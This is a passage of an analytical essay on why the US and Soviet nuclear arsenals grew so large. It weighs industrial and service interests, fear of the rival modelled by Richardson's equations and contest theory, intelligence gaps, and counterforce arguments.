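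Kurth's thesis explains who gets a contract, and when, better than it explains how many weapons a country ends up with. A successor could replace the older weapon one for one, but it adds to the arsenal when it carries more warheads, as Poseidon did. A submarine with 16 early Polaris missiles had 16 warheads, and the same submarine with Poseidon had a nominal 160. But the Navy had military reasons for wanting several warheads on a missile, such as getting past Soviet missile defenses, so the increase is weak evidence that Lockheed's need for work enlarged the arsenal.

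The plants that made the warheads had enough orders in the mid-1950s. Production delays left the forces without enough high-yield bombs in 1956, and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee that he saw no case for a major expansion of production. The stockpile more than doubled between 1957 and 1959. The plants may have been catching up with a backlog, or the services may have found uses for whatever the plants could make. The Soviet evidence for this mechanism is much stronger.

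### Nuclear weapons for the battlefield

The Army took up tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons partly to defend itself against budget cuts. Early in the Eisenhower administration, Radford suggested that the firepower of these weapons would make up for the soldiers the Army was about to lose. He didn't know that the Army had studied the question and concluded that a war with tactical nuclear weapons would need more troops. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, accepted the suggestion anyway and ordered his staff to write the weapons into the Army's main manual. According to AUSA's *A Case Study of Politics and U.S. Army Doctrine*, Ridgway meant the change "as a means to fight against" the cuts.

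The Army's ambitions had grown by the hearings of 1956 and 1957, when General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons: 106,000 for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defense and 20,000 to support allies. The United States had fewer than 6,000 weapons of all kinds in 1957, and it never had more than 31,255. Gavin estimated that a typical field army might use 423 warheads in one day of intense combat, not counting those it fired at aircraft. At that rate, his 106,000 battlefield weapons would have supplied one field army for about 250 days, or five field armies for 50.

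The other services were more modest than Gavin. Admiral Burke and General Twining said the Navy and the Air Force were satisfied with the stockpile planned for 1957 to 1959, though Twining remarked that the Air Force would like a fantastic number of weapons.

In 1961 the Army fielded the Davy Crockett, which looked like a large recoilless rifle and could fire a small nuclear warhead about a mile and a quarter. The historian Bacevich writes that the Army's "nuclear enthusiasm was still high" at the time. The Army had considered mounting the weapon on a flying jeep, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). It also wanted nuclear reactors that it could take to field hospitals by truck, aircraft or sled. Time's *Defense* lists four more tactical Army missiles, including the Honest John, with a range of 12 miles, and the Little John, with a range of 10 miles.

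The rival view is that tactical nuclear weapons were the cheapest way to defend western Europe. The Soviet Union and its allies could field larger armies, and soldiers have to be paid every year. A government that would not pay for enough soldiers could buy nuclear warheads instead. Planners could also derive a requirement for these weapons from a battle scenario. A study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) assumed a large Soviet attack in 1967 that NATO could not stop with conventional forces. In its scenario, NATO turns to tactical nuclear weapons, the Soviet side retaliates in kind, and neither superpower attacks the other's homeland. The group then worked through the fighting in part of the American sector. It did not calculate separate requirements for air defense or medium-range missiles, so the full requirement would have been higher than its estimate.

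This argument explains the administration's motives well. Radford was offering firepower in exchange for soldiers, and firepower was cheaper. It explains the Army's request less well. If tactical weapons were a substitute for troops, the Army should have asked for enough to replace the divisions it was losing, but its own studies concluded that they could not replace any. The Army had an interest in that conclusion, since it was also an argument for more soldiers. Most likely, civilians approved this class of weapon to save money, and the Army then asked for as many as it could find a use for.

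The Army did not get the number of weapons Gavin wanted for it. Brookings' estimate for all American non-strategic weapons, across every service and the whole Cold War, is about a quarter of that number.

### A thousand Minuteman missiles

The Air Force asked for between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The planned total fell from 2,000 to 1,600 before Robert McNamara settled on 1,000. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose a number Congress would find "acceptably large", and that he could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. Krepon quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk.

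McNamara's public statements support Bundy. In September 1967 he said the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, with an average yield of over a megaton. He added that 400 of these, if they reached the Soviet Union, would destroy more than a third of its population and half its industry. By those figures, the alert force could lose four of every five weapons and still do more damage than his standard of assured destruction required. The Minuteman force was a large part of this margin.

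If Bundy is right, the Air Force influenced the number without choosing it. McNamara refused at least 58 percent of what it asked for, and 90 percent of the largest request. But 1,000 could look restrained because the alternatives were 2,400 or more. If the Air Force had asked for 800, a secretary of defense would have found it much harder to buy 1,000.

Bundy was describing a colleague's decision more than twenty years after it was made, and his explanation leaves open why Congress wanted a large number. Some members had Minuteman contracts or missile bases in their states. Others were responding to voters who feared the Soviet Union, so the number may have come from fear as much as from anyone's interest in building missiles.

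The limit of 1,000 also applied only to missiles. By 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 550 of them were Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each. If the other 450 carried one each, the force had 2,100 warheads, close to the 2,400 single-warhead missiles at the bottom of the Air Force's original range. Over two decades, the Air Force made up most of the difference by putting more warheads on the missiles it was allowed.

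### The Soviet factories

Western analysts usually assumed that the Soviet armed forces decided what they needed and that the factories supplied it. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, paid a contractor, BDM, to question people who had worked inside the Soviet system. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the results, including interviews with 22 former Soviet officers, officials and analysts, most conducted between 1990 and 1994, and with seven Americans for comparison. The Soviet subjects included weapons designers, staff of the Communist Party department that oversaw the defense industry, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff.

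These interviews are uneven as evidence. Many subjects disliked tape recorders, so some records are notes and others are summaries the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. Some early subjects would only meet him in groups. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the same material, Hines (1995) acknowledges that memory is selective and that people defend their old institutions. He tried to compensate by asking everyone the same questions and returning to the best-informed subjects over several years. He could not check their answers against the archives, because almost all documents from after 1963 were closed.

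Most of the subjects who discussed the matter agreed that industry had more say than the armed forces over what the Soviet Union built. After a reorganisation in 1965, eight to ten industrial ministries each had the same formal rank as the defense ministry, and they controlled most of the technical information. Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent his career running the arms industry, became defense minister in 1976. General Makhmut Gareev said the military felt it had been "taken over by the enemy". Another general, Gelii Batenin, recalled a long dispute between Ustinov and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff. Ogarkov believed the armed forces should decide the types and numbers of their own weapons, while Ustinov thought the party's Defense Council and the Military-Industrial Commission, which the industrialists dominated, should decide.

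The subjects gave specific examples of what followed.

- The director of a missile plant asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, and the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?" Ustinov took the missiles.
- Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the party's defense industry department, said that stocks of some naval missiles reached eight full loads per submarine, when one and a half would have been enough.
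- The Soviet Union fielded up to 12 types of intercontinental missile at once. A testing official repeatedly proposed cutting them to two or three, and Ustinov refused because he was worried about unemployment.

Hines also cites a July 1991 article in the Soviet army's newspaper by Efim Liuboshits, an analyst at the missile forces' main research institute. Liuboshits wrote that studies in 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces needed for alert duty, and that industry had delivered the surplus without an order from the defense ministry.

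Hines concludes that industry's wish for steady production was the primary cause of the Soviet build-up. Andrew Marshall, who ran the office that had commissioned the study, wrote in a September 1995 memorandum that he was not entirely satisfied with the report and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) infer in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the argument about industry did not persuade Marshall, though the memorandum did not explain his reasons.

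Retired generals had an obvious motive to blame the factories for an arms race that had helped to ruin their country. That motive wouldn't explain why Kataev, who worked on industry's side of the system, said his superiors told him not to concern himself with the waste he had found. Nor would it explain why Vladimir Rubanov, a former aviation ministry official, called the Defense Council an instrument of the Military-Industrial Commission.

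A more serious difficulty is that the military also asked for more weapons, according to the interviews. In July 1969 Soviet leaders met near Yalta to choose between two new missiles, the future SS-19, which carried six warheads, and the future SS-17, which carried four but was better protected against attack. Ustinov and most of the chief designers favoured the SS-17, while Marshal Andrei Grechko, then the defense minister, and the operational commanders wanted the SS-19. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, avoided choosing, and the country built both. Grechko generally believed that more weapons were better, and he opposed spending money on protecting missiles when it could buy additional ones.

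The testimony is also mostly about missiles, while the Soviet total of more than 40,000 is a count of warheads, which a different ministry made. A missile in a warehouse does not necessarily have a warhead, so the surplus that Kataev and Liuboshits describe could have existed alongside a much smaller nuclear stockpile. Their evidence is convincing that Soviet industry delivered more missiles than the forces wanted, but it gives less support to Hines's claim about the build-up as a whole.

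It can also be hard to separate industry's interests from genuine alarm. Sergei Blagovolin, a researcher at a Moscow institute, told Hines that around 1971 he had worked on an estimate that American industry could mobilise within a few months to produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. Blagovolin said officials used this estimate through the 1970s and 1980s to justify Soviet weapons programmes. It benefited both factories that wanted orders and officials who believed it and wanted to be ready.

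### Requests that leaders refused

A claim can be true even when the organisation making it stands to gain from it. In the 1960s the Air Force consistently rated current and future Soviet strength higher than other American intelligence agencies did, and it stood to gain if people believed it. The Central Intelligence Agency predicted that the Soviet Union would have at most 700 intercontinental missiles by 1970. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force disputed the forecast, and the Soviet Union turned out to have 1,440.

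Civilian leaders also cancelled or cut many weapons programs. McNamara's Pentagon cancelled the B-70 bomber and Skybolt, a missile for the B-52, and limited the number of land-based missiles. In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev often cancelled weapons early in their development, and in 1959 and 1960 he cut back artillery and surface ships. The services and factories lost too often to have been able to set the numbers themselves.

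A leader can turn down most of a request and still buy too much. Someone bargaining between 10,000 missiles and none, without a clear idea of how many are necessary, may feel prudent settling on 1,000. The military services and manufacturers could inflate the opening figure, and the final number then depended on how hard the leader pushed back.

Comparing the two superpowers gives a rough test of whether weak leadership lets institutions build more. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, after McNamara had spent six years refusing requests. Brezhnev preferred compromises that gave every faction something, and after his health collapsed in 1976 he hardly governed. Akhromeev, who attended meetings of the party's ruling Politburo in Brezhnev's last years, recalled its members approving major decisions without any real analysis. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986. This fits the weak-leadership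 explanation, but the Soviet Union had also begun far behind. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, its leaders were determined never to be in that position again, and a more vigorous general secretary might have built just as many weapons.

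## Fear of the rival and the cost of falling behind

Soviet leaders who remembered the Cuban missile crisis were afraid enough of the United States to build missiles without being persuaded by factory directors, and American leaders were afraid of them. If fear was the main cause, both countries could have built more than deterrence required without anyone being greedy or foolish. The two governments could have responded sensibly to each other and still ended up with arsenals that neither had wanted.

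### The security dilemma

Saideman's *Why I Don't Study Arms Races* explains that the security dilemma arises because no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state has to protect itself, and its neighbours can't be sure how it will use the weapons it adds. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War broke out, similarly wrote that before 1914 each country had armed to feel secure, but had instead become aware of the others' strength and afraid of it.

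McNamara applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1967. He said that a build-up of offensive or defensive weapons, or even the realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either side intended (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

Uncertainty drives these reactions because a government has to plan for what its rival might have. Relative position also drives them, because a weapon that threatens the rival's forces makes its owner safer only by making the rival less safe. Better intelligence reduces uncertainty, but it does not reassure a government that knows exactly how far behind it is.

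Most strategists think the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. In a model by the political scientist Fearon, both sides arm more heavily when the attacker has an advantage and when a state can build a lot before its rival reacts. But Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that under some conditions a greater advantage for the attacker leads to better outcomes.

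### Planning against the worst estimate

McNamara also said that a planner must prepare for "the worst plausible case". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter collected this and similar remarks in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). Wohlstetter thought American planners did not prepare for the worst case.

A sound argument for McNamara's rule is that wasting money by overestimating the enemy is better than risking the country by underestimating it. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the rival is building the larger of two possible forces. If the loss from being unprepared for that force would be 20 times the price of the additional weapons, buying them is the better bet, even though they will turn out to be unnecessary nine times in ten.

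Two rivals can drive up each other's arsenals even if neither is trying to get ahead. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles, wants only to equal the other, and knows the other's total to within 50 percent. Each builds up to 1,500 to be safe. The new totals could then be as high as 2,250, so each builds to that number, and a third round takes them to 3,375. If satellites cut the margin of error to 10 percent, three rounds take them only to 1,331. This assumes that each side thinks it has to match the other's total. A government that cares only about retaliation can ignore additional enemy missiles unless they threaten the weapons it would retaliate with.

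Counting errors cause only part of the uncertainty. *Arms Races and Cooperation* distinguishes imperfect intelligence from deliberate deception, mistakes of interpretation, and problems of control. The Soviet factories that delivered missiles nobody had ordered are an example of a problem of control. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the Pentagon's interviewers concluded that American analysts had underrated industry's influence and so interpreted the build-up as a sign of aggressive intentions.

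### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, put these ideas into mathematics between the world wars. He wrote x and y for the armaments of two countries and described how fast each changes:

```
dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g
dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h
```

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The coefficients a and b measure how much cost slows each country's buildup, an effect that grows with its own armaments. The terms g and h represent grievance or ambition, and give the rate at which each country would arm even if neither had any weapons.

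The race settles if a × b is greater than k × l, meaning that the combined drag of cost outweighs the combined strength of reaction. Otherwise, with grievances on both sides, armaments grow without limit. For two identical countries with a = 1 and g = 10, setting both rates of change to zero gives a resting point of g / (a − k). If k is 0.5, each country stops at 20, and if k is 0.9, each stops at 100. If k is 1 or more, neither stops arming. Planners who count the rival's weapons as targets produce the same pattern.

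A race can therefore be stable and still very large. Nikolaidou and Smith's *Arms Race Models and Econometric Applications* calls Richardson's model the standard framework for studying arms races with data, and points out that neither country is at fault once the process has started. But Richardson said he was describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. His equations don't show whether governments that did stop to think would behave differently.

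### A contest for a prize

Economists have a model of rivals who do stop to think. In a contest, competitors spend to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Suppose two equal rivals want a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends x while the other spends y can expect

```
100 · x / (x + y) − x
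```

Each side raises its spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. For a prize worth 100, that happens when 100·y / (x + y)² = 1, where x is the side's own spending and y is its rival's. The two sides are in the same position, so x = y = 25. Each then has a 50 percent chance of winning and expects a net gain of 25. If each spent 5, the odds would be the same and each would expect a net gain of 45.

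If the two rivals agree to spend 5 each, both have a reason to cheat. When one keeps its promise, the other does best by spending about 17.4, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 78 percent and its expected gain from 45 to 60. The rival that kept its promise then expects to gain only 17. Both would prefer the agreement to the race, but for the agreement to hold, they need some way to catch cheating before the cheater gains much.

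With more rivals, each spends less but the total rises. With n equal rivals, each spends 100(n − 1) / n².

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The waste is greater still if the highest spender always wins. A rival that knows the other will spend 25 can spend 26 and take the prize, so no fixed amount is safe. Each has to make its spending unpredictable, and in equilibrium each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. The two rivals then spend an average of 50 each, or 100 in total, which is the whole value of the prize. Sometimes they together spend far more than it is worth.

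In Richardson's model, a larger rival always provokes more arming, but in the contest, a rival that is far ahead can discourage the other side from spending. The best reply to a rival that spends y is √(100·y) − y, which rises until y reaches 25 and then falls. It is best to spend 16 against a rival that spends 64, and to give up against one that spends 100.

Nuclear weapons fit the contest model if the prize is superiority, because every additional weapon then improves the odds of winning. But if the prize is the ability to retaliate, both sides can have it at once, and there is a saturation point beyond which more capability no longer improves a competitor's position. By McNamara's early estimates, a few hundred weapons that could survive an attack would reach that point. The contest model explains much larger arsenals only if governments thought that relative numbers mattered well beyond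 it.

### Racing to be first

The economist Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) describes a patent race in which each firm chooses how much to invest in research. More investment makes an early discovery more likely, and the first firm to succeed takes the reward. Loury showed that the firms invest more than would be best for society, because each counts the whole prize as its own gain, though part of that gain is only a loss to a competitor that might have made the same discovery slightly later. More competitors bring the expected discovery forward, even though each one invests less.

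The waste can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the discovery is worth 100 on the day someone makes it, and that each year of delay reduces its value by about a tenth. Each unit invested adds 0.1 to the expected number of discoveries a year. A firm with no competitors would invest 9 and wait about 13 months on average. Two competitors would invest about 25 each and wait about ten weeks. Together they spend 41 more than the single firm to get the discovery 11 months sooner, a gain worth only about 8.

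Governments behaved somewhat like this over new weapons. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than the Americans had expected, and President Truman responded by authorising the hydrogen bomb. Swift's *The Soviet-American Arms Race* says the Soviet Union had caught up again by 1953. But neither superpower could shut the other out as a patent holder can. Being first brought a lead of a few years, so the patent model explains the hurried research better than it explains the tens of thousands of warheads.

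### The bomber and missile gaps

American intelligence twice predicted that the Soviet Union would have far more long-range weapons than it did. In 1956, analysts expected as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, but the Soviet Union had fewer than 200. In early 1960, analysts expected 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the true number was about four.

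Khrushchev caused some of the error, since he wanted the world to think he had more missiles than he did. The Americans also misread Soviet priorities. Wohlstetter points out in the essay in Zarate and Sokolski that the United States underestimated the number of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which were aimed mainly at Europe, and that by 1963 this error roughly offset the overestimate of intercontinental ones.

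McNamara later said that the United States had no evidence in 1961 that the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could, but had expanded its Minuteman and Polaris forces in case it did. With better information, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. His worst-case reasoning doesn't explain why the build-up continued after September 1961, when the United States had that information and had not yet deployed a single Minuteman. Swift suggests that Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, went on building partly so that no future opponent could accuse him of allowing one. Such an accusation would have worked at home only because voters were afraid of the Soviet Union.

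The gaps also account for less of the total than their fame suggests. A thousand Minuteman missiles with one warhead each carried about 3 percent of the warheads in the American stockpile at its peak.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

The clearest case of action and reaction involved different kinds of weapons. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both worked on interceptors that could destroy missiles in flight, and the Soviet Union began to build a system around Moscow. If that system worked, an American retaliation might fail. The United States responded with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. One additional missile can carry ten warheads, and the defender needs at least ten more interceptors to stop them.

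McNamara used the same reasoning against a large American missile defence. He argued that the Soviet Union would build so many more missiles in response that the money would be wasted, and that more Americans might die in a war than if the United States had built nothing. The two governments accepted a version of this argument in 1972, when SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, limited each to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one.

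That agreement put no limit on multiple warheads. By 1972 the United States had used them to take a large lead in warheads, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, and both countries continued to deploy them. If the only purpose of multiple warheads had been to overcome missile defences, there was now much less need for them, though a cautious planner could say that the other side might abandon the agreement. But a missile with several accurate warheads can also threaten several enemy silos, so a weapon meant to overcome defences became a new danger to the other side's missiles. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), recent historians see Washington's approach to the talks of the 1970s as far more competitive than the usual account, in which both governments were trying to preserve mutual vulnerability.

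A government can react to a weapon that does not exist. When President Reagan proposed orbiting lasers and other devices to destroy missiles in 1983, much of the American press laughed at it. Swift writes that the proposal still worried the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who could not be certain the research would fail.

### What Soviet officials feared

Almost all of the former Soviet officials in the Pentagon's interviews said they had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Burr and Savranskaya describe some of the evidence behind this belief, Soviet satellite photographs of American missile silos with fairly weak covers, built close to one another and to their control centre. The high command reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy could only be meant for firing first, although silos built that way to save money would have looked the same.

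Soviet officials feared the United States even when their country had more intercontinental missiles, because they thought American intentions were aggressive and the balance could shift. They also did not expect to win a war. A Defense Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union would lose even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when someone asked him to press a button, and that he asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

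The American war plans of the 1960s support the retired officials who described their country as frightened rather than ambitious, although those officials had an obvious reason to describe it that way. The plans included an option to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. Soviet commanders wanted a similar option, and were preparing for it, because they doubted that enough of their forces would survive an attack to retaliate.

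The interviews also show why the Americans had reason to worry. Soviet planners sought a lead in missiles because they expected the United States to keep trying for one. Officials in Washington could not easily tell whether the Soviets wanted superiority out of fear or in order to win.

### Wohlstetter's objection

From 1962 onwards, the US defense secretaries' reports to Congress usually underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. Wohlstetter (1974) found 51 long-range forecasts in these reports, and Soviet deployments exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top in 42. By the 1970s, most American arms control experts believed instead that the Pentagon exaggerated Soviet plans and then overbuilt in response.

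The forecasts did not improve with practice, but this was easy to miss because each forecast of a total included missiles that the United States already knew about. Wohlstetter gives the example of a rival that adds 100 launchers every year while a forecaster always predicts 10. The forecaster's total is 10 out of 100 in the first year and 910 out of 1,000 in the tenth, so it looks far more accurate even though the yearly prediction is no better. When Wohlstetter excluded silos already finished or under construction, the typical forecast of new ones was about a third of what the Soviet Union built. By 1964, even the Air Force, which benefited when the threat looked large, was forecasting too few for the more distant years.

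American spending didn't spiral upwards either. In 1976 dollars, the budget for strategic forces peaked at $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952, stayed between $24 billion and $28 billion for several years from 1956, and fell to $7.7 billion in 1976. The total destructive area of the strategic force, measured in equivalent megatons, fell by nearly half between 1960 and 1972. Wohlstetter thought the theory of action and reaction had itself misled officials. They assumed the Soviet Union would not try to catch up, because it would expect an American response, and they took this as a reason for the United States to do nothing.

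These figures refute the claim that exaggerated forecasts drove an American build-up through the late 1960s and 1970s. They are much weaker evidence about the 1950s, since Wohlstetter's forecasts begin in 1962. The American stockpile more than quadrupled between 1957 and 1962, when strategic budgets were near their highest and the bomber and missile gaps were in the news. A lower budget can also maintain a very large arsenal, and the American stockpile was about as large in 1977 as it had been in 1962. Wohlstetter's evidence fits an early American surge followed by a Soviet one better than it fits two countries continually pushing each other to build more.

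The argument continues in the National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021), which accuses present-day critics of American nuclear modernisation of repeating the old mistake. The institute supports the modernisation, but its case doesn't depend on that support, and neither did Wohlstetter's.

### Testing for action and reaction

If fear of the rival drove spending, one country's increases should tend to follow the other's. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, looked for this pattern in spending on offensive strategic weapons between 1952 and 1976. They estimated how much each country's spending depended on its own spending the year before and on its rival's.

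Kugler and colleagues found no sign that either country matched the other's spending. For each additional dollar the Soviet Union spent, the United States spent about 35 cents less, though chance could have produced a result of that size. The Soviet response to American spending was close to zero. Allowing two to five years for a reaction revealed no matching either. Each country's own previous spending explained most of the variation in its budget. They concluded that domestic pressures set the budgets and that there was no arms race.

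Their conclusion is stronger than the test can support. A program that begins out of fear may take ten years to complete, and each year's spending will resemble the previous year's, which makes the spending look domestic in origin. The data are also limited. There are only 25 yearly observations, and the Soviet figures are American estimates of what the same weapons would have cost to build in the United States. A negative response isn't necessarily evidence against rivalry, since in the contest model a competitor facing a very large rival does best by spending less.

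Kugler and colleagues also calculated the share of national output that each country spent on these weapons.

| Years | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 1.7 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 1956–60 | 1.7 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 1961–65 | 1.2 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 1966–70 | 0.5 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 1971–75 | 0.4 percent | 2.5 percent |

They read the opposite movements as evidence against a race. But the Soviet share peaked just after the American share began to fall. This could happen if Soviet leaders took five to ten years to respond to the American build-up, a longer delay than the test allowed. Because each side had only one peak, the figures can't show whether Soviet leaders responded slowly or not at all.

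Other tests have found little more evidence that rivals react to each other. Kugler and colleagues review one by John Lambert that did find a reaction in strategic weapons, strongest after two years. They also review one by Charles Ostrom, in which neither fear of the rival nor domestic habit predicted total defense spending better than a random model. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racers. In most pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's, and in the rest, Richardson's equations did not fit. In a summary on the database Grantome, researchers planning a later project called the lack of hard evidence for superpower reactions surprising.

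One reply is that governments react to what they expect their rivals to do. If each side predicts the other correctly, both can move at the same time, and a test that looks for one following the other will find nothing. *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry* (McGinnis and Williams, 1989) tested such a model on American and Soviet military spending and diplomatic hostility, along with American national output. The results were consistent with each state rationally anticipating the other.

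A country can also react in a different form from its rival's buildup. Kugler and colleagues left missile defence out of their figures, so their test could not have detected the American response to the Moscow system. Putting more warheads on existing missiles may also barely show in a budget. These objections to the statistics are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. If a reaction may come early, late or in some other form, almost any history will fit the theory. The individual cases are therefore better evidence than the statistics, and they show that fear influenced particular weapons but not that it determined the totals.

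### When fear justifies a build-up

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, suggests judging a build-up by whether it was the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If so, arming was rational, even if it provoked a race or a war. Otherwise, the build-up was suboptimal, and it made the state less secure and war more likely than necessary.

The Soviet Union had good reason to build up its forces in the early 1960s, when its commanders doubted that they could retaliate at all after a nuclear attack. More missiles would help, and so would stronger silos and better warning of an attack, which political leaders insisted on later in the decade. Marshal Grechko had a much weaker case for adding missiles rather than protecting the ones he had, because vulnerable missiles give both sides a reason to fire first.

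The American expansion of 1961 was a reasonable precaution while Soviet numbers were unknown. After satellites found few Soviet missiles, the best reason to keep building was that the Soviet Union might build quickly later, as it did. But a government worried about that could have spent the money on submarines, which preserve the ability to retaliate and threaten Soviet missiles less directly than accurate land-based missiles do. Fear justified a force that could survive an attack, with a margin for bad luck and bad intelligence, but matching every Soviet missile made sense only if the United States had some use for a lead in numbers.

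Glaser's test applies to one state at a time, so two states can each build up rationally and both end up worse off. In the contest, spending 25 is the right choice for each rival as long as neither can trust the other to spend 5. If inspections or satellites would reveal cheating in time to respond, spending 5 becomes the better choice, and a government that still spends 25 can no longer blame its rival for the expense.

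## The case that the extra weapons were useful

Some strategists think the United States had a use for more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union had, so they don't consider the extra ones excess. They accept that a few hundred warheads would wreck the Soviet Union if they arrived, but doubt that any government could be sure enough of its weapons would survive an attack. They also think a government needed more than the power to retaliate if it wanted to protect its allies, or its own people in a war.

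### The theory of the nuclear revolution

They reject the theory of the nuclear revolution, whose best-known defenders include the political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser. In earlier wars, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy those cities even while losing the war. Once two rivals can both do this even after suffering a first strike, neither can gain enough from a war to justify the destruction it would suffer. According to the theory, further weapons then add nothing, because the rival can still retaliate.

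*Rethinking the Bomb*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, collects several statements of the theory. Waltz wrote that "not much is required to deter" and called American estimates of how much was needed absurdly high. Jervis wrote that nuclear weapons "can kill but not influence". Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued that the technology favours the defender so heavily that other differences between nuclear powers hardly matter. These claims all depend on weapons being much easier to protect or hide than to find and destroy. If so, a country that falls behind can restore its ability to retaliate at little cost.

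The theory of the nuclear revolution predicts what the United States bought poorly. Rovner, in *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, points out that a government following it would have settled for a small arsenal and wasted no money on defences against nuclear attack. He thinks the theory is better at explaining crises, in which leaders repeatedly avoided risks they had been willing to take with conventional forces. But the failed prediction doesn't show that the extra weapons were useful, because Jervis and Waltz were also giving advice, and a government under pressure from its armed services can ignore good advice. Their critics have to show that the extra weapons could serve some purpose.

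### RAND's case against a minimum force

Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen wrote the 1959 RAND memorandum partly to criticize "minimum deterrence", a theory popular in the Army and Navy. They said its supporters wanted to threaten to kill about ten million Soviet citizens, or a quarter of the people in the 135 largest cities. Wohlstetter and Rowen replied that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice that many people in the Second World War and had recovered.

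They also argued that a government in a crisis compares attacking with waiting, and that waiting may look dangerous too. They imagined Soviet leaders who feared an American first strike that would kill 150 million people. Suppose these leaders want to minimise expected deaths, and that striking first would lead to retaliation that kills 10 million. They would then do better to strike if they thought the chance of an American attack was above 10/150, or about 7 percent. If the retaliation would kill 60 million, the threshold rises to 40 percent. A threat of retaliation large enough to deter an attack on an ordinary day may therefore be too small to deter one in a crisis.

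Wohlstetter and Rowen thought that keeping weapons moving would help but would not end the competition. An enemy might track a submarine, shoot down its missiles or evacuate the cities it threatened. They wanted a larger strategic budget, with more emphasis on protecting weapons and communications than on adding missiles and bombers.

The argument is convincing against relying on a threat of ten million deaths, but it doesn't justify tens of thousands of warheads. McNamara's later standard for deterrence meant roughly 50 to 60 million deaths, which about 200 delivered warheads could cause. In addition, the Soviet leaders in its example consider attacking only because they fear an American first strike, and an American force better able to carry one out would increase that fear.

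### Finding and destroying an enemy's weapons

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that a secure retaliatory force is hard to build and that a country can lose it when its rival's technology improves. In a passage quoted in *Rethinking the Bomb*, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green write that the United States "invested massive resources into intelligence capabilities for a first strike" and learned to track submarines and mobile missiles. *Rethinking the Bomb* also quotes historians who found that the Nixon and Ford administrations tried to get beyond parity with the Soviet Union while negotiating arms limits.

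Improvements in accuracy made missile silos easier to destroy. The appendix to the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), a Pentagon analysis, gives a formula for the effect:

```
chance that a target survives n warheads = 0.5^(n × L² / CEP²)
```

Here L is the distance within which an explosion destroys the target, and CEP (circular error probable) is the distance from the aim point within which half of the warheads land. If the two are equal, one warhead has an even chance of destroying the target. Halving the CEP multiplies the exponent by four, so the target's chance of survival falls to 1 in 16. Because L grows with the cube root of the yield, getting the same result without better accuracy would take eight times the yield.

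In 2017, Lieber and Press estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent. If two such warheads were aimed at each of 100 silos, 83 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and 4 at the 2017 rate. Most of this improvement came too late to explain the peak of the American stockpile in 1967.

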